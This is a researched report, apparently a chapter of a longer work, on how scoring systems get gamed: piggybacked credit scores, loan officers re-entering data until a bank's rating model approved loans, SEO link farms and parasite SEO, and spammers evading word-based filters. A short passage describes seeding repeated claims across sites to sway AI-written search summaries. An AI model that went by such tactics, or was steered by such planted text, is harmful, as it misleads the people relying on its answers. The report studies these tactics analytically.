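Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used 16 years of credit data to study young people who are authorised users on someone else's credit card. They call the advantage "nepo credit", after "nepo babies", celebrities' children who follow their parents into show business. Money (2026), a personal-finance site, reports that about 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010. Authorised users' scores are about 30 points higher than those of others their age, and the boost ranges from 22 to 42 points depending on how long they have been on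 the card. They are also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimate that a score 30 points higher saves about $13,000 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

The advantage overstates how well these borrowers will repay. Former authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind than people who started with the same score but had earned it themselves. The difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points for those who had gained the longest credit histories from someone else's account. Their scores fell gradually over the next few years, but many had already received loans by then.

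This seems to conflict with the Federal Reserve's finding that authorised-user accounts help to predict default. Both can be true if a parent's card has some predictive value but raises the score too much. Suppose that 8% of people who earned a score of 650 fall behind, and 6% of those who earned 680. A young man has a score of 680, of which 30 points come from his mother's card. His risk would be 8% if her card had no predictive value, and 6% if it were as good as a record of his own. If his risk were 6.7%, the card would be a real sign of reliability, perhaps because a mother with a good record may help with his bills, but the score would exaggerate it. If the default rate at 650 were instead 6.7%, the same excess of 0.7 percentage points over the rate at 680 would mean that the card had no predictive value. The reported differences alone therefore don't settle how much weight the card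 deserves.

It is also hard to say the young man is gaming his score. His mother may have added him to her credit card account when he was 13, to teach him to use a card or so that he could pay for the bus. His credit file shows the same entry as that of a stranger who paid to be added, and the lender can lose money on either of them.

### Loan officers who tried again

Loan officers, like borrowers, can benefit from a high score. At many banks, they enter the applicant's data and earn a bonus when the loan goes through. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied almost a quarter of a million loan applications at one such bank in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). Their earlier working paper, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes the bank's system in detail.

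A large European bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 using only recorded facts such as age, income, debts and past dealings with the bank. The computer refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not overrule it. But they could change the data and request a new rating as often as they liked. Their bonuses, worth up to a quarter of their salaries, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but only after making them.

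In May 2009 a loan officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan. The customer had debts of €23,000 and earned €1,900 a month, which gave him a rating of 12, and he failed because the cut-off was 11. The officer changed the income on the application to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and he passed. She then apparently had second thoughts, because she rejected the application by hand and changed the debts to €19,000, which made him fail again. She then changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

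The officers made 442,255 requests for ratings on 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 each. A fifth of all requests produced a failing rating, but only 13% of final ones did. Some of the changes must have been corrections, since people forget a second income or misread a pay slip. Berg and colleagues have several reasons to think that many were not:

- Officers made more attempts when the first rating had just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the extra attempts moved to the new one, much as a bunching spike moves with its threshold.
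- Experienced officers tried more often, and so did those who had made few loans in recent months. The published version adds that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year.
- Loans that took more attempts went wrong more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with default rates 10% to 15% higher, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers.
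- Defaults were also more common when the officer re-entered the data quickly, and when she had lowered the customer's costs or debts, which are easier to misstate than income.

The default rates are the strongest evidence of manipulation. If officers had only replaced wrong figures with right ones, the final ratings would have been more accurate, and the number of attempts should not have predicted default. Berg and colleagues estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

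Like some of Colombia's survey staff, the officer falsified the record instead of gaming a proxy. Her case is still relevant to exploitability because it shows how little protection a secret formula gives when users can see the result of every attempt. The simulated borrowers in the work of Ghalme and colleagues had to guess at a hidden rule from their friends' results, while a loan officer could change one number and see the new result moments later, without knowing any of the weights.

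It also complicates comparisons between human and machine assessors. Banks adopt automatic ratings partly because they distrust their loan officers' judgement. This bank had removed that judgement from the decision but left the loan officers in charge of the information used to make it, and they had the same reasons to lend as before. The bank could have fixed much of the problem without changing the model, by limiting the number of attempts or tying bonuses to repayment.

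### Default models and the sale of mortgages

A lender can also make a scoring model fail without changing any entries. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. During that period, lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors relied on a few reported features of each loan, including the borrower's credit score. The lender often knew more from interviewing the borrower or considering their prospects.

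Suppose 100 applicants have identical reported features. Eighty have a 5% chance of default. The other 20 have a 30% chance, for reasons that come up in conversation but not on the form, such as a job that is about to end. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to turn those 20 away, so 5% of the borrowers in its records default. A lender that sells its loans gets the same price for all 100 and has little reason to refuse anyone. If it lends to all 100, four of the 80 and six of the 20 default, or 10% overall, but a model fitted to the first lender's records still predicts 5%.

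Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from years of low securitisation and found that it predicted too few defaults in later years. Its errors were largest for the kinds of borrower about whom unreported facts matter most. Interest rates also predicted default less accurately, because lenders increasingly set them from the reported features alone.

This is the Lucas critique applied to lenders, who had less reason to screen out bad risks once investors relied on the score. In the invented example, the choice of who gets a loan changes, while the borrowers' features and their chances of repaying stay the same. To investors, though, the lender looks much like a decision subject, because it got a good price for loans whose quality it had reason to doubt.

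An investor who retrained such a model in the middle of the boom would have used mostly loans whose borrowers had not yet had time to default.

### When the score itself changes the outcome

Credit scores can be what Perdomo and colleagues call performative, because they affect whether a borrower can get credit and how much she pays for it. A borrower whose score falls may have to refinance at a higher rate, which leaves her less money for her other debts.

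Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used an arbitrary scoring rule to measure this effect. When someone applies for a loan, the lender's check on her file counts as an inquiry and can lower her score. To avoid penalizing people for comparing offers, the rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Someone whose second inquiry comes just after the 14 days end therefore has a lower score than someone whose second inquiry comes just before, although their credit reports are otherwise much the same.

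The extra inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It made no difference to default among people with clean records, but among those who already had negative entries on their files, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points over the next two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this second group is self-fulfilling.

A higher credit score can itself improve a borrower's chance of repaying, which blurs the line between gaming and improvement. If the applicant who borrows from her brother to clear her card for a month has an old missed payment on her file, the higher score might get her a cheaper loan that she is more likely to repay. By the causal test described earlier, her trick would then count partly as improvement. Yet she is no more careful with money than before, and the benefit comes from the lender's reaction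 to the score. A stricter test would count the trick as improvement only if it made her more likely to repay a loan on the same terms, which it does not.

Duarte and Fonseca's findings are also consistent with the research on nepo credit. They compare similar people who have different scores, and find that in one group the person with the higher score does better. The Rice and Wisconsin researchers compared people who had the same score but got it in different ways. A young man whose mother's card raised his score to 680 might well be more likely to repay because he gets a lower interest rate, and still be a worse risk than others with that score. A higher score could also make someone less likely to repay, if it leads him to take out a mortgage he can't afford.

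Scoring companies may have little reason to reduce the defaults that their own scores cause. Suppose that 5% of a safe group and 20% of a risky group default, and that a harsher score makes the risky group's loans more expensive, which raises its default rate to 23%. The scores now appear to separate defaulters from other borrowers better, because the two groups' default rates are further apart. But forecasts become slightly less accurate, because an event with a 23% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. Duarte and Fonseca show more generally that a scorer concerned with forecast accuracy would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, while one concerned with separation would not. Avery and colleagues, like much of the industry, used the KS statistic, which measures separation.

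### Telling improvement, selection and intent apart

Real improvement is the easiest of these to establish, provided that someone runs an experiment. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* describes an experiment with more than 400,000 people who were repaying student loans. Researchers told some of the borrowers that they could look up their FICO scores. That group made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores went up. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so the messages may have corrected some people's optimism. Credit scores are meant to predict late payment, so the drop in late payments was a real improvement. Without the comparison group, a lender would have seen only rising scores, which piggybacking can also produce.

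Selection is harder to rule out, because a borrower's choices can be informative even when they don't change her. *Building Credit Histories* (2025) finds that when someone opens another credit card, her existing lenders tend to raise her limits, especially if she is new to credit. The paper's interpretation is that they treat another lender's approval as good news about her. Even if opening the card didn't make her more reliable, a less reliable person might not have been approved for it. But the inference is only as good as the other lender's decision. If that lender approved her because of a bought account, its mistake will spread to lenders who never relied on her score. Lenders also don't observe how the people they refused would have repaid, so they may never learn that a cautious rule was turning away good borrowers.

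A credit file contains almost no evidence of intent. A wife, a student on his mother's card and a customer of a piggybacking firm can all have the same entry, and later defaults show only whether such people repay less often on average. The evidence against the loan officers was stronger because the researchers could see their attempts as well as the final result. The bank's official systems kept only the final version of each application, but one risk-management database stored every version, and most of the officers didn't know about it. Without that database, the researchers would have seen only that the man in the May 2009 file had debts of €10,000 and met the standard.

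## Observation of web search: how sites game rankings

Site owners game Google's search rankings even though Google keeps its ranking formula secret and revises it several times a year. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of raising a page's position in the results. Some of it is useful, as when the clinic in the earlier example adds the words its patients search for. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO.

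### Links as votes

Early search engines relied mainly on the words in a page, which its owner controls. Google's founders added evidence from other people. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes a way to rate pages by the links between them, and compares it to an idealised surfer who wanders the web at random. At each page he usually follows one of its links, each with equal probability. Now and then he jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of his time that he spends there:

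$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

*N* is the number of pages on the web, *d* is the chance that the surfer follows a link (usually set at 0.85), and *L(q)* is the number of links on page *q*. The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. Each page gets a small equal share from the random jumps, plus part of the rank of every page that links to it.

In a hypothetical web of four pages about running shoes, a buying guide links to a forum and a newspaper article, and those two pages and a shop each link only to the guide. No page links to the shop, so its rank is 0.15/4, or 3.75%. The guide gets the same 3.75% plus 85% of the combined rank of the other three pages, which brings it to 48%.

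The shop's owner then creates six pages that each contain only a link to the shop. He also replaces the shop's link to the guide with links to these pages, so the surfer keeps returning to the shop.

| Page | PageRank before | PageRank after |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | 48.0% | 14.6% |
| Forum | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Newspaper | 24.1% | 7.7% |
| Shop | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Six new pages together | – | 37.0% |

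The shop went from last place to first without a link from anyone else. The trick works because the formula gives every page some rank, whether or not anyone values it, and lets the page pass most of that rank on. Six pages would make no visible difference on the real web, but pages cost almost nothing to make. By the same formula, a shop with 1,000 such pages has about 460 times the rank of an average page, however large the web is.

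Before site owners tried to raise their PageRank, most links came from people who had found a page useful, so useless pages had few. Once links brought in customers, the owner of a bad page could create them as easily as the owner of a good one. A search engine can't offset this by raising a cut-off, as the lender in the earlier example could with padded scores, because it ranks pages against each other. A shop that rises by using a link farm pushes an honest guide down.

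### From stuffed keywords to mass-produced pages

The oldest tricks exploit the words on the page. Google's spam policies define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings, such as in a block of text listing every city a page is trying to rank for. Site owners can also hide the words from readers by using white text on a white background or a font size of zero. Cloaking is a related trick in which the site sends one page to the search engine and a different one to visitors. Householders did much the same under the window tax when they boarded up windows until the collector had gone. It is harder to find an old example that matches white text, because a person judging the page by eye would not have seen the words.

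Google's automated systems look for these practices, and human reviewers can impose a penalty that Google calls a manual action. Either way, the site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Keyword stuffing also seems to have lost much of its value. Bevendorff and colleagues expected top-ranked pages to repeat the keywords from their headings more often in the text, but found that they repeated them less often.

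PageRank gave site owners a reason to acquire links instead. The six pages in the example are a small link farm. Owners can also buy links, swap them with other sites, or leave them in the comments on other people's blogs. Google treats all of these as spam when their purpose is to raise a ranking. It allows paid links, because online advertising depends on them, but only if the site labels them in the page's code so that they pass on no ranking credit.

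People have also gamed rankings through the wording of links, because search engines treat the words that someone clicks on as a description of the page they lead to. In 2003, bloggers agreed to link the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which became Google's top result for those words even though they appeared nowhere on the page. In 2007, Google changed its analysis of links to reduce the effect of such campaigns. Gillespie (2017) argues that a search engine has to distinguish genuine participation from tactical attempts to imitate it, and that this distinction is implicitly political. The bloggers meant what they said about Bush, but they weren't recommending his biography to people who searched for the phrase.

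In 2011 the *New York Times* exposed a scheme to raise the search ranking of J. C. Penney, an American department store. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) recounts how large numbers of irrelevant pages linked to the store's website and raised its position in time for the holiday shopping season. Google responded by substantially lowering the store's ranking, which cut its traffic, but the season was already over.

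Some sites mass-produce pages for rare queries, where each page has few competitors. A page that attracts one visitor a week isn't worth an hour to write, but a program that generates 50,000 such pages can bring in 50,000 visitors a week. In March 2024, Google announced a policy against this practice, which it calls scaled content abuse (Google, 2024). The policy covers pages generated mainly to manipulate rankings, whether by AI, by copying or by hand. Because Google judges the pages by their value to users, it doesn't have to prove how they were made, but it does have to assess the quality for which its ranking signals are proxies.

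Google banned buying lapsed web addresses for their reputation. Its examples include casino pages on an elementary school's former site. The links to such an address are genuine, but the parents and local newspapers who made them were recommending a school.

### Renting out a reputation

A site owner can also exploit the reputation of a site that is still running. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same site. A casino promoter can therefore pay a trusted medical site to host a page about the "best casinos", which then ranks higher than it would on a site of its own. The search industry calls this parasite SEO. Google prohibited it in March 2024 under the third of its new policies, on site reputation abuse, and tightened the rule that November. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that the company's systems are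 also meant to identify sections that differ from the rest of a site and rank them as standalone sites. Google does not regard this as a penalty.

The policy prohibits third-party content that a site publishes mainly because of the site's existing ranking signals. As when American courts assess tax schemes, people have to judge the purpose. Google's reviewers consider whether the page looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality matches, who takes responsibility for it, and whether copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google would probably not act against a newspaper coupon section supplied by a partner company if the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it and links to it from its articles. It probably would act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business publication's site if the article was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from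 the publication's menus.

Publishers objected that Google was punishing them for ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are regular sources of income for news organisations. A manual action could remove a section from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to treat publishers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money. Google, which could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, called the investigation misguided.

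On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying manual actions under this policy to results seen in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. The demotions continue elsewhere. The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applies the revised policy, according to Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy as EU fine could reach 10%*. In October 2026 the Czech technology site SMARTmania still described the inquiry as open in *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*.

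The European version of the policy deters publishers less than the version used elsewhere. Suppose a casino page would attract 1,000 visits a month on its own and attracts 10,000 with a newspaper's reputation behind it. Outside Europe, a newspaper that Google catches may end up with fewer than 1,000 visits, or none. In Europe, the page gradually falls back towards 1,000 and the newspaper keeps whatever it earned in the meantime, so it has little to lose by trying. The fine for reopened windows was a much stronger deterrent. But the European version does much less harm to an honest newspaper when a reviewer misjudges its coupon section.

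The change also lets researchers make an unusual comparison, because Google can now demote a page for someone searching in London but not for someone in Dublin.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

The sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among SEO consultants in the United Kingdom and published his account in 2019. As Kozlowska summarises it, the consultants spent much of their effort working out which techniques were acceptable. Google's guidelines separate good optimisation from bad but leave a wide area in between, where the consultants had to decide for themselves how to behave. Ziewitz concludes that talk of "gaming the system" is too simple because it assumes that users are either good or bad. He regards the moral work of finding an acceptable position as a normal part of dealing with any system that scores people.

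Kozlowska asks whether trading links might be acceptable even if buying them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than J. C. Penney. Google's written policy partly answers these questions by treating bought links and excessive exchanges as spam, with no exception for small firms. But "excessive" is vague, so a consultant has to guess how many exchanges are too many.

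Ziewitz's objection has some force against the definition of exploitability used here, which refers to decisions that are wrong by the assessor's own standard. Google changed its standard for newspapers' commercial pages in 2024 and its enforcement in 2026, the latter under pressure from a regulator, while many of the pages stayed the same. But this doesn't make the distinction between gaming and improvement meaningless. A guide whose author has tested running shoes helps someone looking for a pair more than a shop with six empty pages behind it, regardless of Google's guidelines. The disputed cases mostly concern commercial content that some readers want, such as coupons.

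### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues measured how much optimised content reaches the top of search results. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and sent them to Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, for a total of about 6.6 million results.

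The researchers paid particular attention to affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained such links, but most of the search results did. Pages near the top had more of them on average. These pages were also longer, more repetitive and easier to read, which the researchers interpret as signs of mass production.

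Some of the correlations with rank are as high as 0.98 or 0.99, but they describe averages over all the pages at each position. Averaging smooths out the differences between individual pages, and the researchers say that the features could not predict where a particular page would rank. Affiliate links also do not prove that a review is bad. The researchers class Wirecutter, the *New York Times*'s product-testing site, as authentic even though it earns commissions. But they also cite a user study of medical websites in which people rated the more heavily optimised pages as less expert.

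For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries through ChatNoir, a research search engine covering 200 million popular pages. It uses BM25, a published formula that scores pages mainly by how often the query's words occur in them. ChatNoir returned affiliate pages and outright spam at much lower rates than the commercial engines.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study by Bevendorff and colleagues. They found that such updates reduced review spam only temporarily, with spam repeatedly leaving and re-entering the results, and that search engines seemed to be losing to spammers. The study covers only product reviews, where a click can bring a commission, so it may overstate the problem for searches about history or grammar.

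The researchers also had trouble deciding which sites were spam. Two of them independently sorted the most common sites into categories such as magazines, content farms and spam, and agreed about three-quarters of the time. Most of their disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine or a content farm, or a content farm or spam. If two specialists can't agree on a site, there is no reliable label for training an automated filter. The researchers expect generative AI to make these categories even harder to tell apart.

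### AI-generated answers

Google now answers many queries with a paragraph that a language model writes from pages it finds on the web. Site owners want the model to cite their pages or repeat their claims. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate these responses as well as rankings. Its policies give no figures on how many people try or how often they succeed. The product-review study ended in 2023 and counted only positions in a list of links.

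To appear in a search engine's AI-written summary, a page must first be found by the search system, so links and another site's reputation can still help. The model must then use the page's content, which calls for different tactics. For example, a hotel owner might place the sentence "the best hotel in Whitby is the Seaview" on dozens of sites in the hope that the model will treat repetition as agreement. A reader who sees that sentence on the hotel's own site can discount it, but she may not notice where it came from when it appears in the summary.

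The success of such tricks is harder to measure than a page's rank. The same question can produce different answers at different times, so a researcher has to ask it repeatedly before and after changing a page. A clear gain for one page would also be weak evidence of what happens when everyone copies the trick. Suppose an answer cites five of 50 candidate hotel pages. One hotel might win a place by rewriting its page, but if all 50 do the same, 45 of the rewritten pages will still not be cited.

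### Secrecy and revision as remedies

The long history of search manipulation shows that people can game a rule even when they don't know it exactly and it keeps changing. Secrecy protects the rule less than it might because the results are public. A site owner can rewrite a heading, check her page's position a few days later and study the pages above it. The European loan officers probed a hidden formula in the same way, although they got answers faster and had no rivals changing their own entries at the same time. Google's policies forbid automated queries to check rankings, but optimisers also know roughly what the main features are. Google has told site owners that it uses links to judge relevance, and they can infer from its list of prohibited tricks what has worked. Optimisers can also correct their guesses over years, whereas much of the theory of hidden rules assumes a single guess.

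Revising the ranking system frequently has a similar weakness. Google's status dashboard lists three spam updates and two broader "core" updates to search ranking between March and August 2026, never more than eight weeks apart. A site owner can rewrite a page in an afternoon. An update may make a particular link farm worthless, but as long as links still affect rankings, its owner has a reason to build a better one.

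ChatNoir, a research search engine, suggests that publishing a ranking formula and leaving it unchanged isn't enough to cause gaming either. Anyone can look up its formula, and stuffing a page with keywords ought to fool it, yet it returned less spam than the commercial engines. The most likely explanation is that nobody earns money from a high position on a research engine. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatNoir searches a fixed collection of popular pages, while the commercial engines also have to handle newly published ones.

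Publishing Google's weights could still do harm, because optimisers would no longer need trial and error and the easiest tricks would spread faster. But honest site owners would also learn what they need to change. Measuring whether the harm outweighs the benefit would require two comparable search engines, one with a published formula and one without, and enough money at stake on both.

Web search supports the precedent claim's account of the mechanism, since a link or a borrowed reputation is a proxy that is easier to acquire than a good page is to write. It gives less support to the idea that machines are exploitable because they apply known, unchanging rules. Sites seem to game rankings more because a high position is commercially valuable and because they can easily try again and see the result. A householder in Ludlow had little of either advantage, since he could save only a few shillings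 a year in window tax and needed a bricklayer for each attempt.

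## Observation of spam filters and fraud models

Spammers can repeat their attempts even more cheaply than website owners can, because a message costs far less than a web page. The first widely used spam filters, like early search engines, relied mainly on words, which the sender chooses.

### How a filter weighs words

A Bayesian spam filter learns from mail that people have already sorted. For each word, it compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does. The figures below are invented.

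| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| claim | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If a message contains "prize" and "claim", the filter multiplies the odds by 20 and by 5, which makes them 100 to 1 in favour of spam. If the message also contains "meeting", the odds fall to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. In practice, programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios:

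$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid \text{words})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid \text{words})} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The filter then needs a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a correct decision scores 1 point, delivering spam scores −1, and blocking a legitimate message scores −100, because it might be a job offer. The filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 50.5 to 1. It therefore blocks the message with two of the words and delivers the one with all three.

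The method is called naive Bayes because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. This assumption is false, since a message that contains "prize" often also contains "claim", but the filters still worked well.

A spam filter treats the word "meeting" as evidence that a message is legitimate because people used it to arrange meetings. Spammers can add the word without changing what they are selling, but they have less freedom to remove suspicious words because the message still has to sell the product. A person reading the message would judge the offer, and would hardly think better of it because of one ordinary word.

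### The filter and the spammer as players

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers adapted to naive Bayes filters. The filters were successful at first, but spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When programmers updated the filters to detect these tricks, spammers found others. Each round required rebuilding the filters by hand, and Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work.

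In their model, the spammer knows the filter's weights and makes his best response to them. The filter's designer can work out what that response will be. To judge a message *x′*, the adapted filter therefore adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages *x* that the spammer would have turned into it:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

In the three-word example, 3% of spam contains both "prize" and "claim". If spammers can easily add a word, all of that spam will contain "meeting" too. Only three in 100,000 legitimate messages contain all three words, so the odds that such a message is spam are now 1,000 to 1, and the adapted filter blocks it.

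By the same reasoning, the filter delivers a message that contains "prize" and "claim" but not "meeting", since no calculating spammer would send one. This helps an honest sender writing about a raffle, but it would also let in a spammer who hadn't changed anything.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message cost 100 points.

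| Spammer's changes | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 123 |
| Added characters | 477 | 124 |
| Synonyms | 413 | 196 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add 20 words, while the adapted filter did about as well as if nobody had been gaming it. The adapted filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked one. But the adapted filter was designed with exact knowledge of what the spammer would do, and the spammer had no chance to respond. The test shows how fragile an unprepared word filter was, but it gives a much less reliable estimate of how well adaptation works against real people.

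The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other for several rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the two never reached a stable state. The words he added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, and he dropped them. They then appeared mostly in legitimate mail, so the filter treated them as signs of it again, and he went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. This is a small example of the failure to converge that the theory of performative prediction allows.

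### Anticipating the sender

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the filter the first move, as Hardt and colleagues later did for colleges and lenders. The two sides' interests conflict but are not exact opposites, because a spammer tries to make the filter fail only in order to make money.

Suppose the filter gives each message a score, with positive scores meaning spam. In one version of the model, senders respond by lowering every score by the same amount:

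$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{\rho}$$

Here *w* is the list of weights that the filter puts on words, and *ρ* measures how hard it is to alter a message. A message's score is easier to shift when the filter puts heavy weights on a few words than when it spreads the same total weight over many. During training, the filter has to score past spam high enough that it would still count as spam after losing *κ* points. The lender left the same kind of margin when it raised its cut-off from 600 to 650.

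Another version takes into account that senders have little reason to change mail that already gets through. When alterations were easiest to make, this version predicted about 15 added words and 18 deleted ones per spam message, but fewer than two of each per legitimate message. That seems realistic, since few people reword ordinary mail to get it past a filter.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four archives of real mail, the largest with 169,612 messages that an email provider had collected between 2007 and 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones in date order. They compared the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam. The second version scored clearly higher than logistic regression, a standard method that ignores gaming, in 57 comparisons and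 lower in 5.

The advantage was small on the TREC 2007 archive, which covers only about three months. Brückner and Scheffer think the mail hardly changed in that time, so there was little to anticipate. On the provider's mail, the gap between the methods also narrowed with more training messages. A provider with millions of recent examples might therefore gain little from such a filter, which would also need much more computing.

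The data are better than simulated spam because real spammers wrote the messages, but those spammers were reacting to the filters that existed at the time and had never encountered the ones under test. The order of moves also mattered little. A rival model in which the filter and the sender choose at the same time won 14 comparisons against the second version and lost 16. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) develops that approach further.

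### What filters use besides words

Mail providers now combine the text with evidence that is harder for spammers to fake. *Sender reputation* is a record of how recipients have treated earlier mail from the same server or domain (the part of an address after the @ sign). Like a good credit history, a good reputation takes time to build honestly. Authentication stops others from simply sending mail under the domain's name. The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and a cryptographic signature shows whether a message came from the domain. Authentication doesn't show that the mail is wanted, because a spammer can authenticate mail from his own domain.

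When many people mark a message as spam, the provider can block other copies within minutes and use the reports as labels to retrain its model. Some reports are wrong, because people also mark newsletters they once asked for as spam to get rid of them. Judging senders by reputation can also hurt honest ones, since a new business with no sending history may have trouble reaching its customers, just as a young borrower with no credit history may have trouble getting a loan.

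Retraining requires finding the right examples as well as refitting the model. Cloudflare, which screens email for its clients, describes using a language model to sort malicious messages by type. It found that phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, often imitated ordinary sales offers. The company then began to collect such messages systematically, including borderline ones that older systems had struggled to classify.

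### Machine-written spam

Language models make it easy to reword a message, which makes any filter that depends on wording easier to game. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda measured spammers' use of these models by examining unsolicited and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025 (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). They assumed that people had written all the mail sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and used it as a baseline for testing detectors of AI text.

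By April 2025, at least 51% of the spam studied was machine-written. The share was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers had not changed their strategies and were mainly using AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes, which makes spam harder to detect. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that another author, Asaf Cidon, thinks machine-written spam is no cause for worry as long as it is text.

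Both views could be right. Better grammar removes a clue that a message is spam, but it doesn't improve the reputation of the server that sends the message. The data can't show how much AI affects delivery, because they include only messages that Barracuda detected and not the spam that its systems missed.

Estimates of the AI share also vary widely. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports an estimate from another security company, VIPRE, that is nearly three times the 14% for the same kind of fraud. The companies have different customers and may use different detectors, and outsiders can't check whether a person or an AI wrote a criminal's email.

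Phishing detectors have done well in laboratory tests. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector with an F-measure of 91% on 333 machine-written phishing messages, even though it was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. Another system identified 98.96% of machine-written phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that messages a language model had tailored to people's social media posts were rated better on every measure than phishing that people had reported, but the raters were also language models. None of these results shows what happens after senders adapt to a detector. A detection rate of 98.96% also means little without the false alarm rate, especially where attacks are rare.

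### Why a rare crime is hard to detect

Spam is common, but fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payments in Ireland, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). A hypothetical bank with that rate handles 10 million payments, including 1,000 fraudulent ones of €500 each. Its model stops 98% of the fraud and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000. It catches 980 frauds and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 11 is for an actual fraud. The 20 frauds it misses cost the bank €10,000.

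Suppose criminals then find a kind of payment that the model never flags, and use it for 4% of their attempts. The detection rate drops from 98% to 94%, so the bank misses 59 frauds instead of 20, and its losses triple to about €30,000. The model's overall accuracy is 99.9% because nearly all payments are legitimate, and it hardly changes. If the new method spreads to half of all attempts, the losses rise to €255,000.

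Losses multiply like this only when the detection rate starts close to 100%. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of such fraud attempted in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. If that rate fell by four percentage points, losses would rise by about 13%, or £95 million.

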